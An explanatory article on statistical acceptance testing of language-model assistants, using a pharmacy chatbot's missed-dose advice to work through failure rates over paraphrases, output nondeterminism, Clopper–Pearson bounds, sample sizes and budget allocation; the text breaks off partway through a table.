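# Statistical acceptance testing of language models over sampled paraphrases

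## What is being tested, and which failure rate is the claim about?

Statistical acceptance testing uses a random sample to decide whether to accept something that nobody can inspect in full. The tester chooses a failure rate that would be too high, draws a sample, counts the failures, and accepts the product only if so few failures would be unlikely at that rate. When the product is a language model, the sample consists of the model's answers to one kind of request, worded in many different ways.

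The method comes from factory inspection. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how many items to inspect from a delivered lot, and how many defective ones to tolerate, when checking every item would cost too much. They called the chance of accepting a bad lot the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk. Software engineers later applied the idea to programs. A conventional program usually fails either every time or never on a given input, so the randomness in statistical software testing comes from the choice of inputs. The tester samples inputs according to how often users would supply them and estimates the chance that the program fails on the next one.

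A language model's inputs vary, and so do its outputs for a single input. In *System acceptance testing*, FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, notes that the same answer can be worded differently under identical conditions, so a check has to look for required or prohibited information rather than an exact match. FINOS adds that a pass rate below 100% may be acceptable, but does not specify how far below or how much testing is needed to establish the rate. Answering these statistical questions requires a precise account of what the tester is sampling.

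### The experiment

Suppose a pharmacy offers its customers a chat assistant. One of its medicines has a leaflet that forbids doubling a missed dose. A patient who forgot last night's tablet asks what to do, and the assistant fails if its answer tells the patient to take two. Any other answer passes, even a useless one. (Usefulness matters, but it needs a test of its own.)

The *intent* is what the patient wants to know. A *paraphrase*, written x, is one wording of that intent that leaves the correct answer unchanged. "Forgot my pill last night, take 2 tonight?" and "I missed yesterday evening's dose. Should I make up for it this evening?" are paraphrases of the same intent. If the patient adds a detail that would change a pharmacist's advice, the message has a different intent, even if the wording is similar.

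One trial has two random steps:

1. The tester draws a paraphrase x from the *test distribution*, a probability distribution over wordings.
2. The system produces an output for x, and a *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) labels that output as a failure or not.

A test might draw m paraphrases and sample k outputs for each. With k = 1, every output comes from a fresh draw.

The *per-paraphrase failure probability*, q(x), is the chance that one output sampled for x is a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the "elicitation probability". It is a property of the system that nobody observes directly, because a single output only shows whether that output failed, while q(x) is the fraction of failures in an endless run of outputs sampled for x.

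The *overall failure rate*, p, is the average of q(x), with each paraphrase weighted by its probability D(x):

p = Σ D(x) · q(x)

The failure rate p is undefined until someone specifies the distribution D. The rate over the tester's wordings can differ from the rate over the *usage distribution*, the distribution of wordings that real patients produce.

The two random steps can be treated as one when estimating p. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) define a model's accuracy as its average score over a distribution of inputs, and treat the model as a deterministic function. They point out that any randomness in the output can be absorbed by redefining the input. In the pharmacy's case, the "input" becomes the wording together with whatever chance events shape the answer. One output from one freshly drawn paraphrase then fails with probability p,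 however q(x) varies around that average. This is convenient, but it discards information about how q(x) varies between wordings, which the patient may care about.

The coin-toss model requires test examples to be drawn at random. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark examples may be hand-picked, and that treating them as independent draws is an assumption made for the statistics. If a pharmacist writes 200 plausible questions, the list is useful, but it isn't a sample from any distribution she could name.

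### Why the same words get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, so an early draw affects all later ones.

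*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer-support agent has four candidate tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The lowest-scoring token would deny the customer's request. With the scores unchanged, its probability is 0.1% at temperature T = 0.5, 1.9% at T = 1 and 7.9% at T = 2. If that token instead began a sentence wrongly telling a patient to take two tablets, the failure rate would vary by more than a factor of ten with temperature, which has nothing to do with what the model has learned about medicines. A failure rate therefore belongs to a model together with its settings, and the tester should use the settings that patients will get.

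The same goes for everything else between the patient's message and the reply. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, retries and live databases among the sources of variation outside token sampling. If the pharmacy's assistant looks up the leaflet before answering and sometimes fetches the wrong one, those retrieval errors are part of q(x). A test that pastes in the right leaflet by hand measures a different system, because it leaves those errors out.

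Even with the temperature set to zero, the same wording often produces different outputs. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software always takes the highest-scoring token instead, which in principle gives each wording exactly one output. But computers round when they add, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the effect to the way servers group several users' requests into batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation.

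Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the numerical routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short outputs in a separate timing run on a smaller model.

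A pharmacy that rents its model through a provider's interface generally cannot make this repair. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. With many current models, the tester cannot set the temperature to zero at all. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. *PerfArena* (2026), a leaderboard for the speed and energy use of model-written code, was meant to use temperature zero throughout, but only two of its 13 models could be run that way, and the other 11 ran at their default temperature.

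Low temperature still matters where it is available. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it greatly reduces the variation, and what remains occurs in the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. In a perfectly deterministic system, every q(x) is either 0 or 1, so sampling a second output for the same wording wastes money, and all the randomness in the test comes from which paraphrases are drawn. At an ordinary temperature, q(x) can also take any value in between.

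*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) roughly compares the two random steps. At temperature zero, the fraction of distinct outputs from gpt-4o-mini was about 0.24 when the prompt was repeated exactly and 0.57 when the input was altered. For the smaller llama3.1-8b, the fractions were 0.09 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. Both models are old by now, and a new text is not necessarily a failure, since two differently worded warnings against doubling the dose would count as distinct but both pass. The figures give reason to expect that wording matters as well as sampling, but the pharmacy cannot use them to determine how much either contributes to its own failure rate.

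### The claim as a hypothesis to reject

The pharmacy wants to claim that p is below an *acceptance threshold*, p0. In this example, p0 is 0.1%, or one dangerous answer in a thousand. The test starts by assuming that p is at least p0, and the system passes only if the data give good grounds for rejecting that assumption.

An acceptance test can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* means passing a system whose true failure rate is at or above the threshold (Dodge and Romig's consumer's risk). *False rejection* means failing a system whose true failure rate is acceptable. The tester caps the chance of false acceptance at a chosen level α, usually 5%, a value that Kübler and colleagues attribute only to habit. Under any sensible rule, a worse system is less likely to pass, so if the chance of passing is at most α when the true failure rate p equals the threshold p0, it is also at most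 α for any worse system.

The same rule can be stated using an *upper confidence bound*, which is often easier to report. This bound is computed from the data by a method that gives a value below the true failure rate in at most a fraction α of repeated tests. The system passes if the bound is below p0. α describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that a particular assistant that has passed is bad.

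Starting from "p is at least p0" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the system. Kübler and colleagues put it on whoever claims the system got worse, because they test whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has made it less accurate. They assume accuracy has not changed and accept the compressed model unless there is enough evidence of a decline. If ten trials produced no failures, a test for degradation would give no reason to reject the model. The pharmacy's test could not pass the assistant on those ten trials, because a system that fails once in a thousand outputs gets through ten trials without a failure 99% of the time. When a no-difference test is used to certify safety, running too few trials makes an unsafe system more likely to pass.

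A *clean test*, one in which the judge found no failure, is therefore not automatically a pass. A system with p = 1%, ten times the threshold, has a 37% chance of getting through 100 fresh paraphrases without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰). Sample-size formulas give the number of trials needed for a given p0 and α. Not passing does not prove that the assistant is dangerous either, because the sample may have been too small to tell.

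### The average, the share and the worst case

So far the claim has been about p, an average, which doesn't show how failures are distributed across paraphrases. Suppose the missed-dose question has 1,000 equally likely paraphrases, and consider two assistants. The *spread* assistant fails on every paraphrase once in 1,000 outputs. The *concentrated* assistant always fails on one paraphrase and never on the other 999.

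| | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate p | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of paraphrases with q(x) above 0.05% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Share of paraphrases with q(x) above 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Worst paraphrase | 0.1% | 100% |
| Patients per million with at least one failure, if each asks ten times in the same words | about 9,955 | about 1,000 |

Both assistants have p = 0.1%, which is exactly the pharmacy's threshold, so both should fail. That result comes from the numbers chosen for the example. If the spread assistant's failure probability were halved, and the concentrated assistant's fatal wording were half as common, it would be right to pass both, but one's failures would still be spread out and the other's would still be concentrated.

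The difference is large for patients. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from the spread assistant and repeats the question word for word will almost certainly get a safe one, and the contradiction may prompt them to check the leaflet. With the concentrated assistant, a patient whose wording triggers the dangerous answer gets the same advice every time they repeat the question. In the table's last row, both assistants produce about 10,000 dangerous answers in ten million. The spread assistant gives them to nearly 10,000 patients, almost all of whom see exactly one, while the concentrated assistant gives ten each to 1,000 patients.

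A tester who samples one output per fresh paraphrase cannot distinguish the two assistants by counting failures, however long the test runs. To tell them apart, the tester can sample a second output for a wording that has already produced a failure. One assistant will certainly fail again, while the other will fail again with probability one in a thousand.

Real systems probably lie between these two extremes. Jones and colleagues sampled repeatedly from queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and found many with an elicitation probability below 1% but above zero, including some that the model refused almost every time. The queries with the highest probabilities often accounted for much of the risk. These were hostile queries to 2024 models, so the pattern may not hold for worried patients, but it is a reason not to assume either extreme.

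"The failure rate is low" might mean at least three things. One is that the average p is low. Another is that only a small share of paraphrases, weighted by probability, have a q(x) above some level τ (tau). Jones and colleagues call this share the "behavior frequency". The strongest is that even the worst paraphrase has a low q(x).

The share of paraphrases whose failure rate exceeds τ depends heavily on τ. With τ at 1%, the spread assistant has no paraphrases above the threshold, while the concentrated one has at least one. With τ at 0.05%, every paraphrase of the spread assistant is above it. A claim about the share is meaningless without its τ, and a tester who picks τ after seeing the results can make either assistant look better.

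The average and the share constrain each other. If a share s of paraphrases has q(x) of at least τ, those paraphrases alone contribute at least s·τ to the average p, so s is at most p/τ. For example, if p is below 0.1%, fewer than 10% of paraphrases fail 1% of the time or more. In the other direction, if a share s has q(x) above τ, then p is at most s + τ(1 − s), which it reaches when those paraphrases always fail and the rest fail at a rate of exactly τ. These limits are loose. To estimate the share more precisely, the tester has to sample several outputs per paraphrase, since a paraphrase that fails 1% of the time passes a single check 99% of the time.

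None of these claims means that no patient will ever get the dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues use a separate measure, "aggregate risk", for the chance of at least one failure in n queries. If each of n patients uses a freshly drawn wording, this risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 patients, it is 63% for both the spread and the concentrated assistant.

Random sampling can put an upper bound on the average and on the share because anything the sample is likely to miss can add little to either. Suppose a wording turns up once in a billion draws. A test of 10,000 draws has a 99.999% chance of missing it. But even if the assistant fails on that wording every time, it adds only one part in a billion to p and to the share, so missing it does not invalidate the bound.

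This reasoning fails for the worst paraphrase. Suppose an assistant is safe on every wording, and a tester sees 10,000 clean results and concludes that no wording fails more than half the time. Now suppose the assistant is changed so that it always fails on that one-in-a-billion wording. The tester will almost surely see the same clean results and, using the same method, draw the same conclusion, which is now false. A larger test does not help, because the failing wording could always be rarer. Nor can the tester try every wording. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these are questions about a missed dose, but even those are too many to list. Testing can still show that the worst case is at least as bad as some level, by finding a wording that fails often.

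The tester has to make an assumption about unsampled wordings to get an upper bound on the worst case. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest elicitation probabilities follow a particular curve from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and extend the curve beyond their data. Even so, their "worst query" is the worst of a stated number of randomly drawn queries, up to 90,000 in their experiments, and not the worst that anyone could write. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and for safety it is worse to forecast too low than too high.

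The pharmacy could also change the product so that patients choose from 40 fixed questions instead of typing their own. The worst paraphrase would then be one of those 40, and the tester could sample each as often as needed.

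## How many independent trials does a pass require?

As long as patients type their own questions, the pharmacy can only make a claim about the average failure rate p. The simplest test draws a new paraphrase for each trial, samples one output and records whether it passes or fails.

Each trial of this kind fails with probability p, because p is the average of q(x) over the distribution the tester draws from. The trials are independent if no draw depends on an earlier one and the outputs share nothing, such as a chat history or a stored reply. The number of failures in n trials then follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p.

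Two outputs sampled for the same randomly drawn paraphrase are not independent trials. The concentrated assistant always fails on one paraphrase in 1,000, so two outputs for the same paraphrase both fail with probability 1 in 1,000, while outputs for two separately drawn paraphrases both fail with probability 1 in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) samples many outputs for one fixed prompt. Those trials are independent, but they bound only q(x) for that prompt, not p.

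If the same wording comes up twice by chance, the tester should keep both trials. Discarding repeats would give common wordings less than their proper weight. The opposite problem arises when the test distribution is a file of, say, 10,000 stored messages and the tester works through it in random order without repeating any. Those draws are not quite independent. However, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, note that drawing without replacement is at least as likely to turn up a bad item, so the formula for a clean test errs on the safe side. (Their own subject is search filters, and how to show that a filter has discarded few relevant documents.)

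### The size of a clean test

A system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To cap the risk of false acceptance, the tester needs (1 − p0)ⁿ to be at most α, which means

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p0)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Threshold p0 | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
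| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At the pharmacy's threshold of one dangerous answer in a thousand, a pass requires 2,995 trials with no dangerous answers. A threshold ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% needs only about 50% more.

The *rule of three* gives nearly the same numbers without a calculator. The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p0 the logarithm of 1 − p0 is very close to −p0, so n is about 3/p0. Similarly, after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − α^(1/n).

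Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on how much a better way of choosing wordings can reduce the number of trials. They consider a finite pool of N items, each either good or bad, and an audit that must rule out m or more bad items. The audit may choose each item based on the results so far, but it must pass a pool with m or more bad items with probability at most α, and a faultless pool with probability at least 1 − β. On a faultless pool, any such audit inspects at least (1 − β − α) · N/m items on average. The ratio m/N corresponds to p0, so with α at 5% and β at 10%, the pharmacy's threshold requires at least 850 trials on average, compared with 2,995 for plain random sampling. A method that works wherever the failures are can therefore reduce the number of trials by a factor of about 3.5 at most. To reduce it further, the tester has to assume something about where the failures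 are.

### When the test finds failures

One failure in 3,000 trials doesn't show that the assistant is unacceptable, and the tester still needs a bound. The standard one dates from 1934 and bears the names of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. If the test found c failures in n trials, the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* is the rate p_U at which c or fewer failures would have probability exactly α:

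Σ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i from 0 to c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. When c = 0, only the i = 0 term remains, and the formula reduces to the one for the clean test, (1 − p_U)ⁿ = α.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on automated judges that may decline to give a verdict, gives a short proof that the bound is valid. The chance of seeing c or fewer failures falls as the true rate rises. The bound can therefore lie below the true rate only if the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is under α. This happens in at most a fraction α of tests. The proof uses no approximation, so it holds for any n and any p.

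The bound is the (1 − α) quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c, which most statistical software can compute. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the corresponding formula to compute a lower bound on a success rate.

Software often returns a two-sided interval by default, which splits α between an upper and a lower limit. Nazeri and colleagues use this version, and for a clean test their upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). After 299 clean trials, this limit is 1.23% at 95% confidence, so the system would fail a 1% threshold that it meets under a one-sided bound. The pharmacy doesn't need a lower limit, so it should ask for a one-sided 95% bound, which equals the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval.

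With one failure in 299 trials, the one-sided bound is 1.58%, too high for a threshold of 1%. A tester who wants to tolerate one failure has to run more trials from the start. For p0 = 1% and 95% confidence, these are the smallest plans that allow zero to three failures, with the chance that systems of different quality pass them:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes if p = 0.1% | Passes if p = 0.2% | Passes if p = 0.5% |
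|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

A system with p = 1% passes each of these four plans at most 5% of the time, so they protect patients equally well against a system at the threshold. The extra trials reduce the risk of rejecting a system that is better than required. A system that fails once in 500 outputs, a fifth of the threshold rate, passes the 299-trial plan only about 55% of the time. With 773 trials and three failures allowed, it passes 93% of the time.

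To have a 95% chance of passing the clean test, which allows no failures, a system needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the threshold. If the test allows three failures, a rate about six times lower is enough. This is a strong reason not to choose the clean test just because it requires the fewest trials, unless the developer has good grounds for thinking that failures are extremely rare.

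For the pharmacy's threshold of 0.1%, every plan requires about ten times as many trials. A plan that allows no failures requires 2,995, and plans that allow one, two or three failures require roughly 4,740, 6,290 and 7,750. A system with one-tenth the failure rate of a system in the table has about the same chance of passing.

Test sizes between two plans are a poor choice. A 472-trial test allows no failures, just like a 299-trial test, but it has 173 more trials in which one could occur. A system with p = 0.2% passes a 472-trial test only 39% of the time. Adding one more trial raises that to 76%, because a 473-trial test allows one failure.

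The tester has to choose the plan before the first trial. Switching from the 299-trial plan to the 473-trial plan after a failure gives the system a second chance to pass, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Many published evaluations of language models use a simpler interval, taken from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With p̂ as the observed failure rate, the interval is

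p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. If the test is clean, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the upper bound is zero too. By this formula, a single clean trial would prove the assistant perfect.

The formula also gives too low a bound when failures do occur. With one failure in 299 trials, it gives a one-sided bound of 0.88%, so the system passes a 1% threshold, although the exact bound is 1.58%. A system whose true failure rate is 1% has a 20% chance of producing at most one failure in 299 trials, so a tester who used this formula to limit the false-acceptance risk to 5% would actually face a risk of 20%.

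Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true success rates at random, simulated 200 datasets for each, and counted how often the nominal 95% CLT interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions per dataset, it did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice.

Their advice suits someone who wants an informative error bar on a benchmark score. An acceptance test has a different job. In the main simulation the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so only about one in a hundred lay below 1%, and good coverage averaged over that whole range is compatible with poor coverage at the bottom of it. The interval was also two-sided, whereas acceptance depends only on the upper limit. The alternatives have to be compared at the threshold itself:

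| One-sided 95% upper bound | Clean trials needed for p0 = 1% | Chance that a system with p = 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 | 99% |
| Wilson | 268 | 6.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 298 | just over 5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 299 | just under 5% |

The *Wilson interval* also starts from the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard deviation from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when all the results agree. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model-written text, reports Wilson intervals for conditions in which a model broke the formatting on all 180 prompts. The interval runs from 97.9% to 100%, while the ordinary formula would have given 100% with no uncertainty. For a one-sided test after zero failures, Wilson's upper bound is z²/(n + z²), which is slightly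 too low at 95% confidence. This only slightly raises the risk of passing a model that should fail, but an acceptance test is meant to keep that risk under a stated limit, and the exact bound requires only 31 more trials.

The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the tester believes about p before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The upper bound is then the 95% quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. This equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one more passing trial, so the complaint that Clopper–Pearson intervals are too wide amounts, for an upper bound, to a difference of one trial.

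Many people want to say that p is below 1% with 95% probability, and the Bayesian bound supports that statement. But the statement is only as reliable as the prior, which matters most when the test has no failures. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common default that gives more weight to rates near zero, a system would pass after about 190 trials without a failure. A system with p = 1% would pass this test about 15% of the time. Since the developer and the regulator may have different priors, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the safer basis for an agreement between them.

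### A published claim from zero failures

In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) applied the clean-test formula to a program that uses language models to translate plain descriptions into SysMLv2. Engineers use this formal language to describe the parts of a system and how they connect. The program ran each translation through a checker used in industry and sent any reported errors back to the model for another attempt.

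LaVoie and colleagues ran 151 benchmark prompts on each of four models, for a total of 604 cases. On the first attempt, 51.16% of the outputs passed. With the repair loop, all 604 passed after at most seven repairs. From 0 failures in 604 cases, they calculate a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.495% on the failure rate.

The arithmetic is right, and the paper carefully limits the bound to prompts like those in the benchmark, the mixture of these four models, and this checker and repair program. It also warns that a translation can satisfy the checker and still misrepresent the system the engineer had in mind.

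Independence is harder to justify because the 604 cases contain only 151 different prompts, each used four times. If some descriptions are hard for every model, the cases carry less information than 604 independent draws would. Counting each prompt once gives a bound of 2.0%, which is also the bound for any one of the four models alone. Moreover, the 151 prompts are the benchmark's complete curated set, not a random sample of the descriptions that engineers write.

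The definition of failure matters even more. The loop stops only when the checker reports no errors, so every finished translation passes, and a run fails only if it never finishes. The 0.495% is therefore a bound on how often the loop fails to finish. A pharmacy assistant built the same way would rewrite each answer until an automatic judge approved it. If the same judge scored the test, a result with no failures would show only that the rewriting eventually ends. The pharmacy would need a different judge to find out whether patients receive dangerous advice.

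### Several intents at once

Suppose the pharmacy sells 50 medicines whose leaflets forbid doubling a missed dose. The missed-dose question about each medicine is a separate intent with its own failure rate. If the assistant fails 40% of the time on one medicine and never on the others, the average failure rate is only 0.8%, so a low average would not protect the patients who take that medicine. The pharmacy may therefore want to claim that the failure rate for every intent is below the threshold p0, set here to 1% to keep the numbers small.

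The pharmacy can test each of the 50 intents at the full 5% level, without a stricter α to correct for multiple comparisons, because it makes the claim only if all 50 pass. If the claim is false, at least one intent has a failure rate of 1% or more. The pharmacy can make the false claim only if that intent passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 49 to pass as well cannot raise that probability, whether or not the results are independent.

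The rule has a long history in acceptance sampling. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger studied products that must meet several standards and found that testing each standard separately, and accepting only if all the tests pass, attains exactly the chosen consumer's risk and minimizes the producer's risk.

Even so, that minimum can be high. Fifty tests of 299 trials each, with no failures, add up to 14,950 trials. A system that fails once in 10,000 outputs on every intent has one-hundredth of the allowed failure rate, and it passes any one test 97% of the time but all 50 only about 22% of the time. Allowing one failure per intent, at 473 trials each, raises the total to 23,650 trials and the chance of passing to about 95%. Requiring zero failures on each intent therefore makes less sense as a joint claim covers more intents.

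A list of which intents passed is a different claim, and it does need a correction. If all 50 intents have a failure rate of exactly 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average, two or three would appear on the list, and there is a 92% chance that at least one would. The pharmacy would then tell patients that those medicines had passed when none should have.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. Each intent is then tested at 0.1% instead of 5%, and the clean test grows from 299 trials to 688. The increase is modest because n depends on the logarithm of α. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that ten simultaneous claims at 1% need 528 clean trials each.

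The same correction applies when a developer tries several versions of a system and releases one that passed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) selects among N candidate prompts for an automatic safety judge. It computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for every candidate at 1/N of the allowed error and chooses only among those whose bound is low enough. Without dividing the allowed error by N, a developer with enough candidates would find one that passed by luck.

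The pharmacy can avoid the correction if it fixes an order in advance. It tests the medicines one after another, each at the full 5%, stops at the first that doesn't pass, and lists only those before it. A medicine that doesn't belong on the list can get there only if the first such medicine in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this standard multiple-testing method to choose among successively stricter filters. Each test needs fewer trials than it would with the correction, but the order matters a great deal. If the first medicine doesn't pass, the list is empty, however well the assistant would have done on the other 49.

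## How should a budget be split between paraphrases and repeated outputs?

The plans so far use a fresh paraphrase for every trial, so the pharmacy's clean test at a threshold of 0.1% takes 2,995 paraphrases. Someone has to write or collect each one and check that it leaves the correct answer unchanged, while sampling another output for an existing paraphrase takes little work. Sampling 30 outputs for each of 100 paraphrases would therefore be easier and still give 3,000 outputs, but those outputs usually carry much less information about p. How much less depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across paraphrases.

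### What a repeated output is worth

With m paraphrases and k outputs for each, the estimated failure rate p̂ is the number of failures divided by mk. It varies from test to test for two reasons. The draw may happen to contain too many bad paraphrases or too few, and the outputs for any given paraphrase vary as well. Writing E for the average over paraphrases,

Var(p̂) = Var(q)/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(mk)

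A larger k shrinks only the second term.

A single pass/fail result has variance p(1 − p), which is the sum of Var(q) and E[q(1 − q)]. The *intraclass correlation* ρ (rho) is the share of that variance that comes from differences between paraphrases:

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

Substituting this into the first formula gives

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/(mk) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for mk independent trials. The factor in brackets, called the *design effect*, is how much clustering multiplies that variance. Survey statisticians use the same formula when interviewers question several people in each village.

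ρ is 0 for the spread assistant, so every output counts in full, and 1 for the concentrated assistant, so the second to thirtieth outputs for a paraphrase add no information. If one output for a randomly drawn paraphrase fails, a second output for the same paraphrase fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when failures are rare. At ρ = 0.3, a patient who gets the dangerous answer and repeats the question word for word gets it again about 30% of the time.

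When the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3, a design with 100 paraphrases and 30 outputs each has a design effect of 9.7, so its 3,000 outputs give about as much precision as 309 independent ones. Sampling more outputs per paraphrase hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent outputs never exceeds the number of paraphrases divided by ρ, which is 333 here.

### The cheapest split

Suppose each new paraphrase has a fixed cost, and each output, including the judge's label, has another. For a given total budget, the variance of p̂ is smallest at

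k = √[(cost of a paraphrase / cost of an output) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a paraphrase costs 20 times as much as an output and ρ is 0.3, the best k is 6.8, or about 7. The design with 100 paraphrases and 30 outputs each costs as much as 5,000 outputs. For the same money, the pharmacy could draw 185 paraphrases and sample seven outputs for each. Those 1,295 outputs are worth about 463 independent ones, which is about 50% more than the original design's 3,000 outputs are worth.

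The best number of outputs per paraphrase, k, depends on the square root of the cost ratio, so a rough estimate of the ratio is good enough. The ratio depends heavily on the judge, though. If a pharmacist has to read every answer, an output may cost as much as a paraphrase, and the best k falls to one or two.

### How much does wording matter?

The formula needs a value for ρ. Published figures for the share of variance that comes from prompts range from under 0.5% to about 50%. They do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

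The high figure comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They reworded questions from well-known benchmarks or added typos, extra spaces or personas, without changing the correct answers, and marked each model's answers right or wrong. They then split the variance of these marks into differences between questions and differences among versions of the same question. Differences among versions made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than about a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

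That share isn't ρ, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Differences among versions therefore include run-to-run noise, which is why they call their figure an upper bound on the effect of the changes. If a model answered a question correctly half the time regardless of wording, all of its variance on that question would fall into the "prompt" part. The pharmacy is testing a single intent, so it doesn't need to separate out variance between questions. It needs to divide the "prompt" part into wording and noise, which requires repeated runs.

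The low figure comes from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and collected answers from four models, which gave 141 usable items. Three other models, acting as judges, labelled the answers under several wordings of the judges' instructions, with repeats. The variance of the overall safety score broke down like this:

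| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions, averaged over judges | under 0.5% |

Messing varied the wording of the judge's instructions and kept the tested model's question and answer the same. The result is a reason for caution about judges, whose errors need separate treatment, but it provides no information about ρ.

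Another difference is that Romanou and colleagues decompose the variance of single results, while Messing decomposes the variance of the final average, in which run-to-run noise is divided by the total number of model calls. This noise was large for individual items, yet it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

In another experiment, Messing did vary the wording given to the tested models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Messing excluded it, but reports that counting those responses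 as wrong would raise wording's share of the variance to 70%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) similarly notes that mechanical scoring often fails when an answer departs from the expected format. If the pharmacy's judge misreads one style of answer, and some paraphrases tend to elicit that style, the pharmacy will measure a large ρ unrelated to doses.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) separated the variation among repeated outputs from the variation between prompts. The researchers asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and sampling 100 outputs from each model for each prompt. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

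| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
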